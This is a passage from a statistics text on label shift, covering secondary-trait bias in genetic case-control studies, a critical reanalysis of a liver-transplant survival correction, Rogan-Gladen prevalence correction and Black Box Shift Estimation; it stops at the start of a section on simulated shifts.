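In the original example, comparing people with the same stroke status does not recover the target's overall odds ratio of 1 between the variant and high blood pressure. The odds ratio is 0.2 among people who have had a stroke and 1.09 among people who have not. Under label shift, both are the same in the source and the target. Weighting recovers the target's overall odds ratio by counting each person with a stroke 0.08/0.5 = 0.16 times and each person without one 0.92/0.5 = 1.84 times.

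### Secondary traits in genetic studies

Genetic researchers face this problem when they reuse case-control data to study a second trait. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, recorded about a million genetic variants in women with heart attacks, strokes, blood clots or type 2 diabetes and in a shared group of controls. *Robust Estimation for Secondary Trait Association in Case-Control Genetic Studies* (Tapsoba, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2014) explains that the investigators then wanted to know which variants affect blood pressure. Blood pressure is a secondary trait here because the study selected women by disease.

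Two 2009 papers, one by Monsees, Tamimi and Kraft and the other by Lin and Zeng, analysed when ordinary regression fails in such data. According to *Secondary Phenotype Analysis in Ascertained Family Designs* (2016), Monsees and colleagues showed that the bias depends on how common the disease is and how strongly it is related to the trait and to the variant.

Tapsoba and colleagues list conditions under which ordinary regression remains valid. One is that the disease is unrelated to the trait among people with the same variant and other covariates. Another is that the variant is unrelated to the disease among people with the same trait, which is enough when the trait has two values, such as high or normal blood pressure. Selecting people by disease then amounts to a label shift in the trait, so the logistic slope stays the same and only the intercept changes. For a continuous trait in a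 linear regression, the variant must also have no effect on the trait. A true effect of zero is then still estimated as zero, for the reason given at the start of this section.

Most variants in a genome-wide study affect neither the disease nor the trait, so ordinary regression gives correct results for them. False findings occur mostly among variants that affect the disease, the ones that interest researchers most.

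Tapsoba and colleagues simulated such a variant in cohorts of 10,000 people and drew about 500 cases and 500 controls from each. The variant had no effect on a two-valued secondary trait, but it raised the risk of disease, especially in people with the trait. Ordinary logistic regression found a significant effect on the trait in 81% of 1,000 datasets, when a correct test would have done so in 5%. Its estimates of the log odds ratio were too high by 0.31 on average, or about 2.8 standard errors. With a bias of that size, the coverage formula above gives 19%, and 18.6% of the intervals in the simulation contained the true value.

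When the variant raised the odds of disease equally for people with and without the trait, the error rate was 5%. Some bias remained, but it was too small to matter in a study of this size. In two simulations with a continuous trait, the error rate was 77% with an interaction, where the variant's effect on the odds of disease depended on the trait, and 8% without one. Tapsoba and colleagues chose the interactions that produced the large error rates, so these results do not mean that most published findings on secondary traits are false.

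In *Modeling Secondary Phenotypes Conditional on Genotypes in Case–Control Studies*, Brownstein, Cai and colleagues (2022) compared several simple remedies that researchers have tried. They simulated studies of 1,000 cases and 1,000 controls for a disease that affects about 10% of the population. They varied the variant's effects on the disease and on a continuous trait, and included one setting in which the trait was the time until an event. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals for the variant's effect on the trait.

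| Analysis | Continuous trait, seven settings | Time until an event |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on everyone | 53% to 94% | 0.6% |
| Adding disease status as a covariate | 0% to about 94% | 100% |
| Cases only | 0% to 95% | 23% |
| Controls only | 21% to 94% | 40% |
| Weighting to the population's disease rate | 94% to 96% | 94% |

Adding disease status as a covariate to account for the sampling did worse than ordinary regression in most of the settings with a continuous trait. *Control Function Assisted IPW Estimation with a Secondary Outcome in Case-Control Studies* (2014) also states that this adjustment generally biases the estimated effect of the variant. The adjustment compares people with the same disease status, and in the stroke example those comparisons gave odds ratios of 0.2 and 1.09 when the true odds ratio was 1.

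Using only the controls is safer when the disease is rare, because people without the disease then make up nearly the whole population. In *Using cases to strengthen inference on the association between single nucleotide polymorphisms*, Li, Gail and colleagues consider this approach valid for a rare disease, and find that standard methods that also use the cases produce far too many false findings when there is an interaction. But a disease that affects 10% of people isn't rare, and in the simulation by Brownstein and colleagues with the strongest effect on disease, the controls alone gave an effect on the trait of about -0.27 per copy of the variant, when the true effect was -0.12.

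Lutz, Hokanson and Lange (2014), in *An alternative hypothesis testing strategy for secondary phenotype data*, instead test whether the variant and the trait are independent among people with the same disease status. Their test takes less than a second per variant. Lin and Zeng's method, which models the disease, the trait and the variant together, can take from five minutes to an hour when the computation does not converge. In simulations with a disease rate of 1% or 5% and no interaction, the faster test kept its error rate at the intended level. Label shift does not change whether the tested hypothesis is true, so the result applies to both the source and the target. However, independence among people with the same disease status is different from independence in the population. In the stroke example, the variant and the trait are independent in the population, but a large enough study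 would reject the hypothesis that they are independent among people with the same disease status. Lutz and colleagues recommend screening all the variants with their test, then using Lin and Zeng's method, available in the program *SPREG*, to estimate the effects of those that pass.

The same problem occurs when researchers select people by a continuous outcome. *A Unified Method for Detecting Secondary Trait Associations with Rare Variants* examines samples drawn from the top and bottom 5% of a primary trait and finds that estimated effects on a secondary trait are biased even when the true effects are zero.

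Correcting for the sampling doesn't always change the conclusion. Brownstein and colleagues applied ordinary and weighted analyses to a study of chronic jaw pain, with 166 cases and 1,435 controls. They looked for variants that affect how many other pain conditions a person has. After allowing for the number of tests, neither analysis showed a significant association for any of the 2,924 variants.

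### Irrelevant covariates in a wrong model

A wrong model can also produce a false finding about a covariate that has no effect on the outcome. If a relevant covariate enters the model in the wrong form, an irrelevant covariate correlated with it can get a nonzero coefficient that partly compensates for the error. The size of that coefficient depends on the outcome frequencies.

Suppose 40% of the target population doesn't smoke, 40% smokes lightly and 20% smokes heavily. The risk of some disease is 1% for non-smokers and light smokers and 10% for heavy smokers. Half of the heavy smokers have stained fingers, and nobody else does. The stains are harmless, so heavy smokers have a 10% risk with or without them.

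A researcher codes smoking as 0, 1 or 2 and fits a logistic model with one slope for smoking and one coefficient for stained fingers. The log odds don't rise from 0 to 1 but rise by 2.4 from 1 to 2, while the model assumes that both steps are equal. The best straight line is therefore too low for heavy smokers. A positive coefficient for stained fingers improves the fit because it raises the prediction for heavy smokers who have them.

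The model's odds ratio for stained fingers is about 1.3 in the target, where 2.8% of people have the disease, and about 1.7 in a source with equal numbers of cases and controls. The line fits the heavy smokers better in the target because most of the information there comes from the few cases, most of whom are heavy smokers. In the source, non-smokers and light smokers have more influence on the line.

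With 1,000 people, the test statistic for stained fingers would be about 2.4 in the source and 0.5 in the target. A study of that size would typically find a significant effect of stained fingers, which are harmless, in the source but not in the target. In a model with separate terms for light and heavy smoking, the true coefficient for stained fingers would be zero in both populations, because the shift preserves conditional independence.

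Weighting the source to match the target would lower the odds ratio from 1.7 to 1.3, but not to 1, because the model is also wrong in the target. In a target study of about 30,000 people, the stains would be statistically significant about 80% of the time.

Methods that use a model of the disease to correct for the sampling can also produce false findings if that model is wrong. Tapsoba and colleagues tested a likelihood method that had an error rate of about 5% with the right disease model, but 60% when the model left out the interaction between the variant and the trait. Even a small missing interaction raised the rate greatly. In another simulation, which had no interaction, omitting a relevant covariate from the disease model raised the rate to 22%. The error rate of simple weighting stayed close to 5% in both simulations because weighting needs only the probability that each person enters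 the sample. But in the simulation without an interaction, the variance of the weighted estimate was about two and a half times that of the likelihood estimate with the right disease model.

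## A measured case: liver transplants under private and public insurance

Zong and colleagues took their liver transplant data from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network in the United States. They kept adult white patients who had a single transplant between 2010 and 2013. The source population is the 4,509 patients with private insurance, and the target population is the 3,131 who relied mainly on Medicaid, the public programme for people with low incomes, or Medicare, the public programme mainly for people aged 65 and over.

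The outcome is the time from the transplant until the liver fails or the patient dies. One covariate is the patient's MELD score on joining the waiting list, which is higher for more severe liver disease. The others are whether the patient was in intensive care, elsewhere in hospital or not in hospital before the operation, the length of the hospital stay afterwards, the sum of the donor's and recipient's ages, and the donor's age minus the recipient's.

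The records include lifespans for both populations, and those of the publicly insured patients tend to be shorter. Zong and colleagues hid the target population's lifespans, estimated its coefficients without them, and compared the results with an oracle estimate, obtained by fitting a model to the hidden lifespans. The oracle estimate is a useful benchmark, but it comes from a sample and has its own standard error.

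### Lifespans that are only partly known

For 32.6% of the source patients, the researchers know only that the liver was still working when contact with the patient ended. Statisticians call this right censoring. If a patient drops out after four years, the liver lasted more than four years, so recording a lifespan of four years would understate survival. Leaving out such patients would usually understate it too, because the longer a liver lasts, the more time there is for contact to end before it fails.

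The standard remedy is the Kaplan-Meier estimator, which counts censored patients for as long as they remain under observation. Suppose one of ten livers fails after a year, so estimated survival is 90%. Two patients then drop out, and one of the remaining seven livers fails after three years. Estimated survival at three years is 0.9 × 6/7, or about 77%.

The remedy works if the patients who drop out would have fared like those who stay. Zong and colleagues assume that the time of censoring is unrelated to both the lifespan and the covariates. Ordinary survival regression makes a weaker assumption, which allows older patients, for example, to drop out more often. The stronger assumption may be unrealistic, because Krishnamoorthy, Tjandra and colleagues (2026) describe shifts in the censoring distribution as common in clinical data in *Survival Analysis with Limited Overlap and Censoring Distribution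 Shift*. Zong and colleagues plan to relax their assumption. Their theory also requires follow-up long enough to observe the longest lifespans, which is impossible for transplants from 2010 onwards if some livers last 20 years.

### Fitting the target's model to the source's lifespans

The method starts with a parametric model for the target, q(t | x; θ), which is a formula for the distribution of the lifespan t given the covariates x. The symbol θ stands for the formula's unknown numbers, including the coefficients. If the target's lifespans were available, a researcher would choose the θ that makes them most probable.

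Without them, the researcher can still work out what the model implies about the covariates of livers with a given lifespan. By Bayes' rule,

q(x | t) = q(t | x; θ) q(x) / q(t; θ),

where q(t; θ) is the average of q(t | x; θ) over the target's covariates. Under label shift, source livers with lifespan t have the same distribution of covariates. The likelihood of a source patient with covariates x and lifespan t is therefore

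p(t) p(x | t) = p(t) q(x) × q(t | x; θ) / q(t; θ).

Neither p(t) nor q(x) contains θ, so only the last fraction affects the estimate.

Suppose half of the target's patients are at high risk and half at low risk, and the model gives their livers constant hazards of 0.2 and 0.1 per year, or average lifespans of 5 and 10 years. High-risk patients should then account for 62% of the livers that fail after 2 years and 21% of those that fail after 20 years. If the percentages among the source's livers are different, another θ will fit better. The number of source livers that fail after 2 years doesn't matter, so the difference in lifespans between the populations doesn't distort the fit.

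This example also shows how the method can estimate how long livers last in a population without any recorded lifespans. At lifespan t, the log odds that a liver belongs to a high-risk patient are

ln(0.2/0.1) - (0.2 - 0.1)t.

The starting value gives the ratio of the two hazards and the rate of decline gives their difference, so together they determine both hazards.

Censored patients need an extra step. If contact with a source patient ended at time c, the lifespan could be anything longer than c, so the likelihood adds up all the possibilities. Leaving out q(x), it is

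∫ p(t) q(t | x; θ) / q(t; θ) dt, from c to infinity.

Here p(t) stays inside the integral, so the researchers estimate it from the source's Kaplan-Meier curve. They estimate q(t; θ) by averaging the model's formula over the covariates of the target patients in the sample, so they don't have to assume a particular shape for either distribution. They then search numerically for the θ that maximises the product of the likelihoods of all source patients.

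Zong and colleagues also derive a formula for the standard errors. Since the estimate depends on both samples, a very large source sample cannot make up for a small target sample.

### When the method can find a unique answer

Two different values of θ might imply the same covariates at every lifespan, and no amount of data could then distinguish them. To exclude this, Zong and colleagues require that for any two values θ and θ', the ratio

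q(t | x; θ) / q(t | x; θ')

depends on x. They show that several common models meet this condition, including the proportional hazards model with a Weibull baseline, in which the hazard rises or falls as a power of time. At least one covariate must affect survival, however. If none does, the covariates look the same at every lifespan and contain no information about how long livers last in the target.

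Even a covariate that affects survival may not be enough to determine the target's median lifespan. Zong and colleagues construct an example in which the covariate changes only how widely the logarithm of the lifespan, in years, varies around zero. Lifespans of two years and half a year then go with the same covariates, because their logarithms are equally far from zero. The target's covariates therefore cannot show which of the two is its median lifespan.

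### Performance in simulations

Zong and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 250 to 1,000 patients from each population. They planned 500 datasets for each setting and tried four types of survival model. The 95% intervals contained the true value in 89% to 98% of datasets, depending on the setting and the parameter. With 1,000 patients from each population, the range was 93% to 97%. In all the simulations, label shift held exactly and the model for the target was correct, so the results show how the method performs under ideal conditions.

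The results for one type, the accelerated hazards model, are less reassuring. The reported coverage percentages could not have come from 500 datasets. In seven of the eight settings, they match totals of 254 to 286 datasets, so the results probably omit almost half of the simulations. If the fitting failed in the missing simulations, the method may be harder to use with this model than its coverage suggests.

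### Two reversals

For the liver data, Zong and colleagues used 20% of the records to choose among five models and the other 80% to compute the corrected estimates. They compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The model with the best BIC was an accelerated failure time model with an exponential baseline, in which each patient's hazard is constant over time.

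The table gives the estimates with their 95% confidence intervals. Estimates in the "source" column are not corrected for the shift, and those in the "corrected" column come from the new method. The two rows on the patient's condition compare other patients with those in intensive care.

| Covariate | Source | Oracle | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of ages | -0.1369 [-0.1820, -0.0918] | -0.1173 [-0.1659, -0.0687] | -0.1190 [-0.1986, -0.0394] |
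| Donor's age minus recipient's | 0.0609 [0.0166, 0.1052] | 0.0320 [-0.0150, 0.0790] | 0.0378 [-0.0371, 0.1127] |
| Initial MELD score | 0.0435 [-0.0004, 0.0874] | 0.0706 [0.0226, 0.1186] | 0.0873 [0.0150, 0.1596] |
| Hospital stay afterwards | -0.2255 [-0.2598, -0.1912] | -0.2277 [-0.2675, -0.1879] | -0.2107 [-0.2595, -0.1619] |
| In hospital, not intensive care | 0.1867 [0.0607, 0.3127] | 0.1978 [0.0492, 0.3464] | 0.2284 [0.0516, 0.4052] |
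| Not in hospital | 0.1999 [0.0770, 0.3228] | 0.2726 [0.1285, 0.4167] | 0.3183 [0.1329, 0.5037] |

A positive coefficient appears to mean a longer lifespan. If so, livers fail sooner in older people and after long hospital stays, and last longer in patients who were not in intensive care. A higher MELD score would also go with a longer lifespan, which is surprising because a higher score indicates more severe disease.

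The age difference is significant in the source analysis but not in the oracle or corrected analyses. The MELD score is significant in the oracle and corrected analyses but not in the source analysis. The other four coefficients are significant in all three. Zong and colleagues conclude that the two reversals "highlight the risk of ignoring label shift".

### Do the coefficients really differ?

A difference in significance is weak evidence of a difference in coefficients. Gelman and Stern (2006) illustrate this point in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" is not Itself Statistically Significant* with two studies that estimate effects of 25 and 10, each with a standard error of 10. Only the first estimate is significant. But the difference between the estimates is 15, with a standard error of √(10² + 10²), or about 14, so the two studies are quite compatible.

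The same calculation applies to the liver data, because the source and oracle estimates come from different patients. For the age difference, the estimates differ by 0.0289 with a standard error of 0.033, which gives a test statistic of about 0.9. For the MELD score, they differ by 0.0271 and the test statistic is about 0.8. None of the other four covariates has a larger test statistic. If all six coefficients were identical in the two populations, the squared test statistics would average about 1. They average 0.4, so the estimates are closer together than one would expect from sampling error alone.

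The MELD score also misses significance in the source, but its interval extends only 0.0004 below zero. Its p-value is 0.052, compared with 0.004 in the oracle analysis. The gap looks larger for the age difference, with p-values of about 0.007 and 0.18. But Gelman pointed out in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that results with a similar pair of p-values, 0.005 and 0.2, are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. When both estimates are uncertain, the standard error of their difference is larger still.

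Reversals like these would be common even without any shift. The average of the two estimated coefficients for the age difference, weighted by their precision, is 0.047. If that were the true coefficient in both populations, the effect would be significant in exactly one of the two analyses about 50% of the time, given this study's standard errors. For the MELD score, the same calculation gives 45%.

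These results don't prove that the coefficients are equal, because the study is too small to settle the question. It would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in either coefficient only if the true values differed by about 0.09, which is more than any of the estimates for these two covariates.

### Could label shift have caused the reversals?

Under label shift, an effect that is exactly zero in one population is also zero in the other. So if the model is correct and the target's true coefficient is zero, label shift cannot explain the first reversal, and the significant result in the source would be a chance finding. However, the target's true coefficient may be small but not zero.

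Label shift is also a poor explanation for the two reversals together. The updating formula, applied in reverse, makes p(t | x) proportional to q(t | x) / rho(t). In the target's model, the covariates affect lifespan only through their sum weighted by the coefficients. Since rho(t) doesn't contain x, they affect lifespan in the source only through the same sum. Label shift can change how strongly this sum affects survival, but not the relative weights. Fitting the same type of model to the source should therefore give six coefficients that are all roughly the same multiple of the target's.

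The estimates don't follow this pattern. The age difference's coefficient is 1.9 times as large in the source as in the oracle analysis, and the MELD score's is 0.6 times as large. The coefficient of the hospital stay, which is the most precisely estimated relative to its size, is almost the same in both. Sampling error could easily produce these ratios, and so could a violation of the label shift assumption.

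### What the correction contributed

For four of the six covariates, including the two whose significance changed, the corrected estimates are closer to the oracle estimates than the source estimates are. They are further away for the hospital stay and for patients who were in hospital but not in intensive care. Every corrected interval contains the oracle estimate, but so does every source interval for these six covariates.

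The correction also made the estimates less precise. Their standard errors are 1.6 times the oracle's for the age difference and 1.5 times for the MELD score, partly because the method has no lifespans from the target. Another reason may be that it used only 80% of the records, which alone would raise the standard errors by about 12%.

Larger standard errors make a non-significant result more likely, whether or not the estimate has improved. If the correction had left the source's estimate for the age difference at 0.0609 and changed only its standard error, the interval would have run from -0.014 to 0.136, and the result would still have become non-significant, in agreement with the oracle. The lower precision can't explain the MELD result, which became significant because the estimate doubled to 0.0873, though this was higher than the oracle's 0.0706.

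### Is label shift plausible here?

Zong and colleagues tested the label shift assumption before hiding the target's lifespans. They estimated the distribution of the covariates at each lifespan in both populations and added up the squared differences. They then resampled the data many times to see how large this total would be by chance. The p-value was 0.104, which they interpreted as support for the assumption.

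With a p-value of 0.104, the test did not detect a violation of label shift. That would be good evidence for label shift only if the test usually detected violations large enough to matter, and Zong and colleagues report no simulations of its power. The test also requires lifespans from both populations, so a researcher with none from the target population could not run it.

The label shift assumption may not hold here. It requires patients whose livers lasted equally long to have the same age distribution under both types of insurance, but most people become eligible for Medicare at 65, so the Medicare patients are probably older. The causal argument also favours covariate shift, because a patient's age and health affect how long the liver lasts, not the reverse. The source's coefficients would need no correction under covariate shift.

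### Which model did the source analysis use?

The paper's text and its table of results seem to describe different models for the source. According to the text, the source estimates come from a proportional hazards model with a Weibull baseline, while the oracle uses the accelerated failure time model that Zong and colleagues selected. The Weibull baseline has two parameters, but the table gives only one for the source. The signs of the coefficients also suggest that the source and the oracle use the same model. A positive coefficient in a proportional hazards model normally means a higher hazard and a shorter lifespan, so the source's signs should be the opposite of the oracle's, but all six match.

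The BIC values are also puzzling. The exponential model is a special case of the Weibull model, so the best Weibull fit must be at least as good as the exponential fit. With this many patients, the penalty for the extra parameter could raise the Weibull model's BIC by at most about 9 points above the exponential model's, but the reported value is 24 points higher. Either the reported Weibull fit is not the best one or the paper describes one of the models inaccurately. No later version appears to have resolved these discrepancies. If the source and oracle analyses used different models, part of the difference between their estimates would come from the models rather than the patients.

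### The baseline differs more clearly

If both analyses used the exponential model, the populations differ most clearly in its baseline parameter, λ. The source estimate is 2.0020 [1.8960, 2.1080] and the oracle estimate is 1.7996 [1.6732, 1.9260], a difference of 2.4 standard errors. Covariate shift alone would leave λ unchanged, so this difference is evidence that covariate shift is not the full explanation. Differences in income or in care after the operation, which the model does not include, might also affect survival.

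The corrected estimate of λ is 1.7120 [1.4992, 1.9249], less than half as far from the oracle as the source estimate. Its standard error is large, which Zong and colleagues attribute to the lack of lifespans from the target. If λ is the logarithm of a typical lifespan, as its higher value in the longer-lived population suggests, the source model would overstate the lifespans of publicly insured patients by about 22%, and the corrected model would understate them by about 8%. The liver data are therefore better evidence that ignoring the difference between the populations distorts survival predictions than that it changes which covariates matter.

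## Recovering the target's outcome frequencies from a classifier's errors

Zong and colleagues had to assume a survival model for the target before they could estimate anything about it. When the outcome has only a few categories, a researcher can often estimate how common each one is in the target without such a model. Dividing each category's frequency in the target by its frequency in the source gives the density ratio rho(y).

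The information comes from the target's covariates. Under label shift, their distribution is

q(x) = Σ q(y) p(x | y).

The researcher can measure q(x) in the target and p(x | y) in the source, so only the frequencies q(y) are unknown.

### When the covariates determine the frequencies

This equation can have more than one solution. Lee and colleagues give an example with three outcomes, numbered 0 to 2, and a single covariate X that is either 0 or 1. In their target population, 7/12 of the cases have X = 0. At least two sets of outcome frequencies produce that share:

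| Outcome | Share of its cases with X = 0 | First solution | Second solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/5 | 6.25% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 1/8 | 10% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 2/3 | 83.75% | 82.9% |

If we remove 130 cases with outcome 0 from a population and add 112 with outcome 1 and 18 with outcome 2, the population loses 26 cases with X = 0, a fifth of the 130 removed. It also gains 26 cases with X = 0, 14 with outcome 1 and 12 with outcome 2, so someone who sees only X cannot detect the exchange.

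A larger sample would not help, because both solutions fit the target's covariates perfectly. The data restrict outcome 2 to between 82.1% and 84.6% of the target, but outcome 0 could make up anywhere from zero to 17.9%.

The outcome frequencies in this example are ambiguous because cases with outcome 0, taken together, look exactly like a mixture of 86% outcome 1 and 14% outcome 2. Ambiguity can also arise when no outcome looks like a mixture of the others. Suppose every patient has exactly one symptom, and each disease causes one of two symptoms with equal probability. Disease A causes fever or a cough, B a cough or a rash, C a rash or a headache, and D a headache or fever. An equal mixture of A and C then produces each symptom in a quarter of patients, and so does an equal mixture of B and D. A unique solution is guaranteed only if the covariate distributions of the outcomes are linearly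 independent, meaning that none of them equals a weighted sum of the others, even one with negative weights.

Lee and colleagues express the requirement as a completeness condition, which also applies to continuous outcomes. If each outcome is given a score, and the average score among source cases is zero at every value of the covariates, then all the scores must be zero. Their example has three outcomes, with source frequencies of 5/16, 1/2 and 3/16. It violates the condition because scores of -13, 7 and 3 average zero both among cases with X = 0 and among cases with X = 1.

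The condition concerns only the source, so a researcher can check it there. For an outcome with finitely many values, the condition requires the covariates to take at least as many values as the outcome. This is not sufficient, although Lee and colleagues say the condition requires nothing more. The four diseases above have four symptoms between them, but the frequencies of the diseases are still ambiguous. With two outcomes, any covariate whose distribution differs between them is enough.

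### Correcting a count of positive tests

Rogan and Gladen (1978) presented the best-known correction for two outcomes in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*. They showed that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and explained how to adjust it.

Suppose a test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, and 24% of the target population test positive. They include 80% of the people with the disease and 10% of the people without it. If v is the prevalence, then

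0.24 = 0.8v + 0.1(1 - v),

and so v = (0.24 - 0.1)/0.7 = 20%. The general formula is

v = (t + specificity - 1) / (sensitivity + specificity - 1),

where t is the share of positive tests.

The formula does not include the source's prevalence. The only figures a researcher needs from the source are the sensitivity and specificity, which label shift leaves unchanged. In the invented pneumonia clinic, coughing serves as a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. In January 23.5% of patients cough, which gives a prevalence of (0.235 - 0.2)/0.7 = 5%. This is the correct prevalence, and calculating it did not require diagnosing any of the January patients.

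The formula also supports Lipton and colleagues' suspicion that when the model flags 5% of patients in their hypothetical clinic in January, more than 5% have pneumonia. Suppose the model detects 60% of pneumonia cases and wrongly flags 0.04% of other patients. In August, when 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, the missed cases and false alarms cancel out, so the model flags the right number of people. In January, the missed cases far outnumber the false alarms, so a flag rate of 5% implies that about 8.3% of patients have pneumonia.

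### How precise the correction is

The denominator, sensitivity + specificity - 1, is known as Youden's index, or J. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0 for a test that is positive equally often with and without the disease. If the researcher knows the sensitivity and specificity exactly and tests n people in the target, the standard error of the prevalence is

√(t(1 - t)/n) / J.

With 1,000 people, the estimate of 20% has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. A test that is barely better than chance has a J close to zero, and dividing by it makes the standard error very large. At J = 0 the formula gives no estimate, because the share of positive tests is the same at any prevalence.

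Researchers rarely know the error rates exactly. They usually estimate them from a validation study, in which people take both the test and a more reliable one. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the formula that Rogan and Gladen derived for this case. If the validation study includes n₁ people with the disease and n₀ without it, and s and c are the estimated sensitivity and specificity, the standard error is

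√(t(1 - t)/n + v² s(1 - s)/n₁ + (1 - v)² c(1 - c)/n₀) / J.

The table applies both formulas to 1,000 people from a target with a true prevalence of 20%. The last column assumes a validation study of 100 people with the disease and 100 without it.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Standard error, error rates known | Standard error, error rates estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 points | 4.1 points |
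| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 3.8 points | 10.2 points |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 7.8 points | 21.7 points |
| 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.1 | 15.8 points | 44.0 points |

Testing more people in the target cannot remove the uncertainty that comes from the validation study. For the test in the first row, even an unlimited target sample would reduce the standard error only from 4.1 to 3.6 points. Specificity matters most when the disease is rare, because most of the people tested are then healthy.

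An example from Edwards and colleagues shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few people without the disease. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. A separate validation study had found 208 positive results among 221 people with HIV and one among 32 people without it. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The estimate would have been 5.7% if the validation study had found no false positives, and -1.0% if it had found two.

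The estimate is negative when the share of positive tests is lower than the estimated false positive rate, and it exceeds 100% when that share is higher than the estimated sensitivity. Edwards and colleagues point out that no true prevalence could produce these combinations. Either chance has distorted one of the numbers, or the validation study's error rates do not apply to the target.

### Many outcomes at once

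Lipton and colleagues extended the correction to any number of outcomes with a method called Black Box Shift Estimation (BBSE), which uses a classifier as the test. The classifier can be a neural network whose inner workings nobody understands, and it need not be accurate or well calibrated, because the method measures its errors and corrects for them. The method uses only the classifier's prediction for each X-ray, so it avoids the hard task of estimating p(x | y) for images with many thousands of pixels.

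The method has four steps:

1. Split the source data in half and train the classifier on one half.
2. Run it on the other half and record how often each prediction occurs together with each true outcome. This table is the confusion matrix, C.
3. Run the classifier on the target and record the share of cases that receive each prediction.
4. Find the density ratios that reconcile the two.

The last step rests on an equation like Rogan and Gladen's. Write ŷ for the classifier's prediction. Since ŷ depends only on x, label shift implies that q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y). The target's share of each prediction is therefore

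q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y) = Σ p(ŷ, y) rho(y).

There is one such equation for each possible prediction, so the number of equations equals the number of unknown ratios.

Suppose a classifier predicts whether each patient has flu, pneumonia or neither. In the source, 50% of patients have neither disease, 30% have flu and 20% have pneumonia. The table gives the classifier's confusion matrix, as shares of all source patients, and the share of target patients who receive each prediction.

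| Prediction | Truly neither | Truly flu | Truly pneumonia | Share of predictions in the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.40 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.67 |
| Flu | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Write r₁, r₂ and r₃ for the density ratios of neither, flu and pneumonia. The first row gives the equation

0.40r₁ + 0.06r₂ + 0.02r₃ = 0.67,

and the other two rows work in the same way. The solution is r₁ = 1.6, r₂ = 1/3 and r₃ = 0.5. Multiplying by the source frequencies shows that 80% of the target has neither disease, 10% has flu and 10% has pneumonia. Counting the predictions would have put flu at 17% and pneumonia at 16%, because healthy people are so common in the target that the few whom the classifier gets wrong outnumber the real cases it misses.

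The equations have a unique solution if the confusion matrix is invertible, meaning that its columns are linearly independent. This is the earlier condition on the covariates, applied to the classifier's predictions. The predictions can fail the condition even if the covariates meet it. For example, a classifier trained in August on very few cases of pneumonia may never predict the disease, which leaves a row of zeros in the matrix.

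One remedy Lipton and colleagues suggest is to average the classifier's predicted probabilities instead of counting its predictions, since patients with pneumonia may receive higher probabilities even if none reaches the cut-off. Another is to merge outcomes that the classifier cannot tell apart, which loses their separate frequencies but can still give accurate estimates for the rest. Maximum likelihood methods use the predicted probabilities of each case rather than their average.

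The split in the first step leaves less data for each use, and Lipton and colleagues suggest that using the same cases twice may be worthwhile in practice, though it introduces a bias they could not quantify. The danger is greatest with a network that has memorised its training cases. It would make almost no errors on them, so a correction based on the confusion matrix would leave the target's predictions almost unchanged.

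### How far the estimated ratios can be wrong

Lipton and colleagues bound the error of BBSE in terms of σ, the smallest singular value of the confusion matrix. σ is the smallest change in the predicted frequencies that a change of size one in the density ratios can cause. As with J, a small value means that two very different targets can produce nearly the same predicted frequencies.

For k outcomes, n_P held-out source cases and n_Q target cases, the sum of the squared errors in the density ratios is, with high probability, at most

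(constant/σ²) × (‖rho‖² ln(n_P)/n_P + k ln(n_Q)/n_Q),

where ‖rho‖² is the sum of the squared density ratios. The first term comes from the source sample and the second from the target sample, so a huge amount of unlabelled target data cannot make up for a small source. Large ratios also increase the error. Lipton and colleagues therefore advise anyone who can choose the training data, and knows nothing about the future target, to collect equal numbers of each outcome.

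Even for a perfect classifier, σ equals the frequency of the rarest outcome in the source. With ten equally common outcomes, σ is 0.1, and if 0.1% of patients in the source have pneumonia, σ is 0.001.

The guarantee applies only if n_P is greater than 80 ln(n_P)/σ². For a perfect classifier and ten equally common outcomes, that means more than about 91,000 held-out cases. The method still worked in Lipton and colleagues' main experiments, which had only 60,000 training images, so the requirement is probably much stricter than necessary.

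Maity, Sun and Banerjee (2020), in *Minimax Optimal Approaches to the Label Shift Problem*, studied the case of two outcomes. They made assumptions about how smoothly the covariates' distributions vary, and measured how many more errors a classifier makes in the target than the best possible rule. They showed that without target outcomes, as the samples grow, no method can make this excess shrink at a faster rate in the worst case than Lipton and colleagues' approach does. Another method could still be more accurate by a constant factor, which may matter a great deal in practice.

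### Detecting a shift

A researcher can also use the classifier's predictions to test whether the outcome frequencies have changed at all. If label shift holds and the confusion matrix is invertible, the predictions have the same distribution in both populations exactly when the outcomes do. They can therefore run the classifier on held-out source cases and on target cases, then compare the predictions with a standard two-sample test. This is much easier than comparing whole images, because tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions grows.

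Lipton and colleagues tried this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They made training, validation and test sets of 20,000 images each, then removed some of the 5s from the first two. When they removed none, their test gave false alarms at the intended rate. When they removed half of the 5s, it detected the change more often than a leading test that compared the images directly, and nearly as often as a test that used the true digits. Training the classifier for longer made their test more powerful.

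The quality of the classifier matters just as much in the clinic. With 1,000 patients from August and 1,000 from January, the number with a cough would typically rise from about 201 to 235, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. A statistical test on these counts would usually miss the change, even though the prevalence of pneumonia has risen fiftyfold. A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 0.04% would flag about one patient in August and 30 in January, which would make the change obvious.

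A significant result shows that the populations differ, but not that label shift is the reason. Flu could also raise the share of coughs.

### Experiments with simulated shifts

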